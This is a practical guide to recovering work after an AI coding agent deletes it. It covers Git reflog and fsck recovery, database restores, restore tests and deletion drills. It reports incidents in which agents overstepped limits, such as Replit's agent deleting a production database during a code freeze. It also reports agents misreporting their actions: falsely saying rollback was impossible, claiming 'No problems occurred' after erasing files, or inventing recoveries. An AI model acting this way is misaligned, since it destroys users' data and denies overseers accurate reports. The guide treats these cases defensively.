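Leaving the editor and terminals open after a deletion can help with recovery. An open tab may still have the old text in its undo history, and a terminal may show the ID of a dropped stash or an overwritten commit.

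Next, copy the whole project folder and the agent's session logs to another disk:

```sh
cp -a ~/work/shop /media/usb/shop-after
cp -a ~/.claude /media/usb/claude-after
```

The copy of the folder should go on another disk, because writing to the same disk can overwrite the deleted files. Until they're overwritten, recovery software can sometimes retrieve them from a hard drive. The odds are poor on most solid-state drives, which erase freed space on their own. Running `git clone` isn't a substitute for copying the folder, because a clone leaves out the reflogs, the stashes and all uncommitted work.

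The copy should be checked before anyone relies on it. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Anthropic's Cowork agent copied 110 legal documents out of iCloud with `cp -a`, the command used above, and then deleted the originals, but the copies were zero-byte placeholders. Comparing total sizes and opening a few files takes a minute.

Credentials should be revoked on the service's website, from a computer the agent doesn't use. Deleting a token from the laptop doesn't disable it, and other copies may exist. If the live system uses the same key, revoking it will cause an outage unless a replacement is in place. Revoking normally comes after copying, but it should come first if the agent is still deleting things or runs somewhere you can't stop it.

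Where to search depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Where to look first | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | The reflog | Unreachable commits, other clones, the Git server |
| Staged changes | Unreachable objects in Git | Editor history, session logs |
| Unstaged edits | Editor history and checkpoints | Session logs, snapshots, a `wip/` branch |
| Untracked or ignored files | Editor history and snapshots | Backups |
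| A cloud database | The provider's list of deleted resources and snapshots | Backups elsewhere, provider support |

### Searching Git

A search can take days, so turn off Git's clean-up in the affected repository first:

```sh
git config maintenance.auto false
git config gc.auto 0
git config gc.pruneExpire never
git config gc.reflogExpireUnreachable never
```

The first two lines stop automatic maintenance, and the last two cover someone running `git gc` by hand. According to Git's manual, `never` stops Git from deleting unreachable objects and from expiring the reflog entries that matter here. All four settings should be removed once the work is back.

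Lost commits are usually still in the reflog, because moving or deleting a branch leaves the commits themselves in place:

```sh
git reflog                    # where HEAD has been, newest first
git log -g                    # the same, with authors and dates
git branch recovered ab1afef  # give the lost commit a name
```

Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* works through an example in which a hard reset drops the two newest of five commits. The reflog shows the reset on its top line and the newest lost commit, `ab1afef`, on the next. Creating a branch at `ab1afef` brings back both commits. This is safer than running `git reset --hard ab1afef`, which an agent may well suggest, because another hard reset would wipe any surviving uncommitted edits.

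If the reflog is gone too, `git fsck` can list commits that nothing leads to:

```sh
git fsck --unreachable --no-reflogs | grep commit
```

The `--no-reflogs` option adds commits that are reachable only through the reflog to the list. In a busy repository, the list can contain hundreds of commits from old rebases, so it helps to check their dates with `git show`.

A dropped stash is a merge commit, which makes it easier to pick out:

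```sh
git fsck --unreachable | awk '/commit/ {print $3}' |
  xargs git log --merges --no-walk --format='%H %ci %s'
```

Git's manual for `stash` gives a similar command that searches for "WIP", which finds stashes with the default message but misses any that were given a custom message. `git stash store <id>` puts a recovered stash back on the list.

Staged contents need one more command:

```sh
git fsck --lost-found
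grep -rl "monthly_total" .git/lost-found/other
```

According to Git's manual, the first line writes the contents of each dangling blob (one that no other object refers to) into `.git/lost-found/other`. The files are named by ID, so the second line searches them for a phrase from the lost file. There may be several versions, one for each time somebody staged the file. All of them are dated to when the command ran, so you have to compare their contents to find the latest.

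These searches also work in the copy on the other disk, and running them there is the better choice if an agent is helping.

### Other clones and the Git server

A colleague's clone often has the missing commits, and a build server's clone may have them too. Asking people to create a branch at their current commit before they pull helps preserve those commits.

After a force-push, the hard part is often finding the ID of the commit it replaced. jvt.me's *How to Undo a git push --force* (2021) shows that the push itself prints the old and new IDs, with the old one on the left. If that output is gone, the laptop that pushed has a reflog for its record of the server's branch:

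```sh
git reflog refs/remotes/origin/main
```

The second line of the result is normally the commit to restore. It can be the wrong one if somebody else had pushed since the laptop last fetched, because the laptop never received those commits.

GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes GitHub's own record of pushes, force-pushes and branch changes, which includes the user behind each one. The list can be filtered to show only force-pushes, and "Compare changes" shows what a push altered. Anyone who can read the repository can open the list, but before 2023 customers had to contact support for it, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). If the agent pushes with the developer's credentials, the list will show the developer as the user, not the agent.

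The commit may exist only on the server. In *Recover commits deleted by force push*, a user had overwritten two commits and had never fetched them. GitHub's support staff explained that changing `/commit/` to `/tree/` in the old commit's web address opens the project as it was at that commit. The branch menu on that page can create a branch from the commit, which anyone can then fetch.

### Editor history, snapshots and provider support

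You can look for edits that never reached Git in the editor's history and the harness's checkpoints, and save what you find under new file names. Session logs are also worth searching, even when they seem unlikely to help, because logs did comparatively well in Hapuarachchi's study of recovery reports.

It's best to restore a snapshot or database backup to a new location, but some services don't allow this. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring a production database to an earlier moment replaces the live data, and that the user can then go further back but not forward. Exporting the damaged database before starting preserves any records that arrived after the deletion. The best moment to try first is the latest one that might be early enough. If the deletion happened some time between 2:05 and 2:10 p.m., restoring to 2:09 leaves the option of trying 2:07, but restoring to 2:00 needlessly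 loses at least five minutes of good data.

The team should contact the provider while the search is still going on, because any hidden copy may soon expire. The support ticket should include the resource's ID, the time of the deletion with its time zone, and a request to stop any scheduled erasure.

### Checking what the agent says about the loss

People naturally ask the agent what happened and whether they can undo it. Jason Lemkin did in July 2025, and the answer was wrong.

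Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses, and had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the production database. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the deletion removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` after the database appeared to be empty.

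The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had "destroyed all database versions". Heise online reports that it also told him there were no automatic backups. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that Lemkin wrote "the rollback did work" a day after first posting about the deletion. Fortune describes a manual recovery and heise online describes an imported backup, but Lemkin's own post is the best evidence of what he did, and nobody disputes that the data was recovered.

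Anyone could have checked the agent's claim that a rollback would not work in a few minutes. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had announced rollback for code and data two months earlier. SaaStr calls the agent's answer deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a confident guess seems more likely. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, credits the recovery to Lemkin's decision to try the rollback anyway. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known what he knows now.

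Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users could restore a backup with one click after a mistake by the agent, NDTV reports. Replit then gave the agent access to the documentation and separated development databases from production ones. Because of that separation, a checkpoint rollback no longer touches the production database, according to Replit, so somebody who copies Lemkin's fix today would recover only the code and the development data. Production data needs a separate point-in-time restore, which covers the past seven days by default. Users can shorten that window to six hours or turn the restore feature off.

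An agent can also wrongly suggest that nothing needs recovering, which may be worse because people then stop looking for the lost data. Zhong and colleagues collected a case in which an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Another agent deleted the specification it was working from and then claimed to know nothing about it. In some of the Git losses, agents invented recoveries. Agents apologized in 21% of the reports that record a reaction, which is better than denying the deletion but doesn't show what can be recovered.

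Agents can still be very good at the search itself. In August 2026 the developer Daniel Saidi meant to reset a branch to the server's version, reset it to `main` instead, and force-pushed the result. This removed 46 commits, more than two weeks of work, both on his machine and on GitHub. *Some things are never truly lost* describes how he had already started redoing the work when he asked Claude Code, as a long shot, whether it had a copy of the old code. It had none, but it looked through the reflog and found the last commit before the reset. One command restored the branch:

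```sh
git branch -f v11_0 1ebf4628
```

Saidi believed the work was gone and the agent corrected him, the reverse of what happened to Lemkin. More importantly, Claude Code ran a command and returned a commit ID that Saidi could inspect, while Replit's agent offered only a conclusion. Until an agent provides the command, its output and an ID or path, "it's gone" and "I've restored it" are equally unproven. For restored code, running the tests and `git diff --stat` against the expected version will expose most false claims. Using a new session that can read the copy but can't write to the original is also wise.

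### Restore tests

A restore test checks in advance that a backup contains usable data. Alexey Grigorev set one up after losing the DataTalks.Club database, and it runs every night without him:

1. At 2 a.m. AWS makes its usual automated backup.
2. At about 3 a.m. a small scheduled program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program runs a simple query on the new database, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`.
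4. If the query works, the program stops the new database, so that he pays for its storage but not for computing time.
5. The program deletes the previous night's copy.

Deleting the old copy last is sensible because a failed test then leaves yesterday's working copy in place. The routine also gives him a recent database he can start if production goes down.

The query is weaker than it could be. It fails if the database won't open or the table is missing, but an empty table also returns a count, namely zero. A better check would compare the count with the previous night's and look at the newest record:

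```sql
SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM orders;
```

If the count has dropped by a tenth, or the newest order is three days old, the restore worked but there is a problem with the data that was backed up.

Grigorev's routine needs permission to delete databases, so a bug in its last step could delete the wrong one. The routine's login should be allowed to delete only databases whose names begin with something like `restore-test-`. The routine tests only the automated backups, so his separate copies in S3 need their own test, perhaps once a month.

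To test a Git backup, a developer can clone it into an empty folder, run `git fsck` and build the project. It's best to do this on a machine that has never had access to the backup. A restore on their own laptop may succeed only because the backup's password is stored there.

### How much loss and downtime to accept

Two targets determine how often to make backups and how quickly a restore must finish. The recovery point objective is the longest stretch of recent work that a team is willing to lose. The recovery time objective is how long the team can manage without the data.

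Suppose a database is backed up at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m. Any data added or changed in those 21 hours could be lost, which for most businesses includes the entire working day. A second backup at 2 p.m. would cut the gap to nine hours.

The worst-case data loss is slightly longer than the interval between backups, because an unfinished backup is no use. If a nightly backup takes 30 minutes and the deletion comes just before it finishes, the newest complete copy is almost 24.5 hours old. To lose no more than four hours of data, the team would have to start a 30-minute backup at least every 3.5 hours.

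A fast restore doesn't reduce the data loss. With his nightly copy, Grigorev could have had the course platform running again within minutes of an 11 p.m. deletion instead of waiting 24 hours, but he would still have been missing everything added after 2 a.m. If AWS later recovered a newer version, he would also have had to merge in any homework submitted since the restore.

Restore time should include everything from the deletion until people can work again. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to notice the loss, 20 to find the person with the password, 30 to download the backup, 40 to import it, and 15 to check it and reconnect the application. That is two hours, of which downloading and importing take 70 minutes. Writing the instructions down and giving a second person the password may save more time than a faster connection.

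### A deletion drill

A deletion drill tests whether backups would survive an agent's attempt to delete them, which a restore test can't show. In the drill, the team tries to delete every copy using the agent's own credentials, then restores from whatever is left.

The drill needs a disposable replica, which is a small repository and database with the same branch rules, backup settings and permissions as the real ones, filled with made-up data. Its names and labels should follow the same pattern as the real ones, because permissions sometimes depend on them. Any locked backup in the replica should have a one-day lock, because nobody can delete the backup until the lock expires.

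Testing deletion on replicas from the agent's shell is especially risky because the agent's credentials probably reach the real system too. Before the test, the team should make a new backup of production that those credentials can't reach. A person should then type the commands in the agent's shell, using the full ID of each replica. Telling the agent to delete every backup it can find would test its access more thoroughly, but it might find and delete the real ones.

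For each copy, the tester tries the strongest deletion available, including the step that turns off any protection. An administrator then checks from a separate login whether the data still exists, because the response alone can mislead, as it does when S3 only hides a file. The results for a small online shop might look like this:

| Copy | What the tester tried | Result | Possible data loss | Time to restore |
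|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local `.git` folder | `rm -rf .git` | Deleted | | |
| Branches on the Git server | Force-push and branch deletion | Both refused | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Automated database backups | Deleting the database and its backups | Deleted | | |
| Manual database snapshot | Deleting it by ID | Deleted | | |
| Nightly dump in locked storage | Deleting the version by ID | Refused | 24.5 hours | 70 minutes |
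| Nightly dump on a server that pulls | Logging in with every key on the laptop | No access | 24.5 hours | 95 minutes |

After a disk failure, this shop can lose at most five minutes of orders, because its automated backups can restore the database to almost any moment. After a deletion by the agent, only the nightly dumps remain, and the shop could lose up to 24.5 hours of orders. Before the drill, it might have assumed the five-minute limit applied in both cases. If its targets are four hours of lost data and two hours of downtime, it meets the downtime target but misses the data target by about 20 hours.

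It could fix this by making the dumps every three hours, or by removing the agent's permission to delete database backups. Removing the permission is free and keeps the five-minute figure, but it works only if nobody restores the permission later, so doing both is reasonable.

Someone who didn't set up the backups should do the timed restore, using only the written instructions. This drill is worth repeating after any change to the agent's logins, the harness or the backup settings, and perhaps twice a year otherwise. The quicker test with a single throwaway backup takes a few minutes and can run every month.
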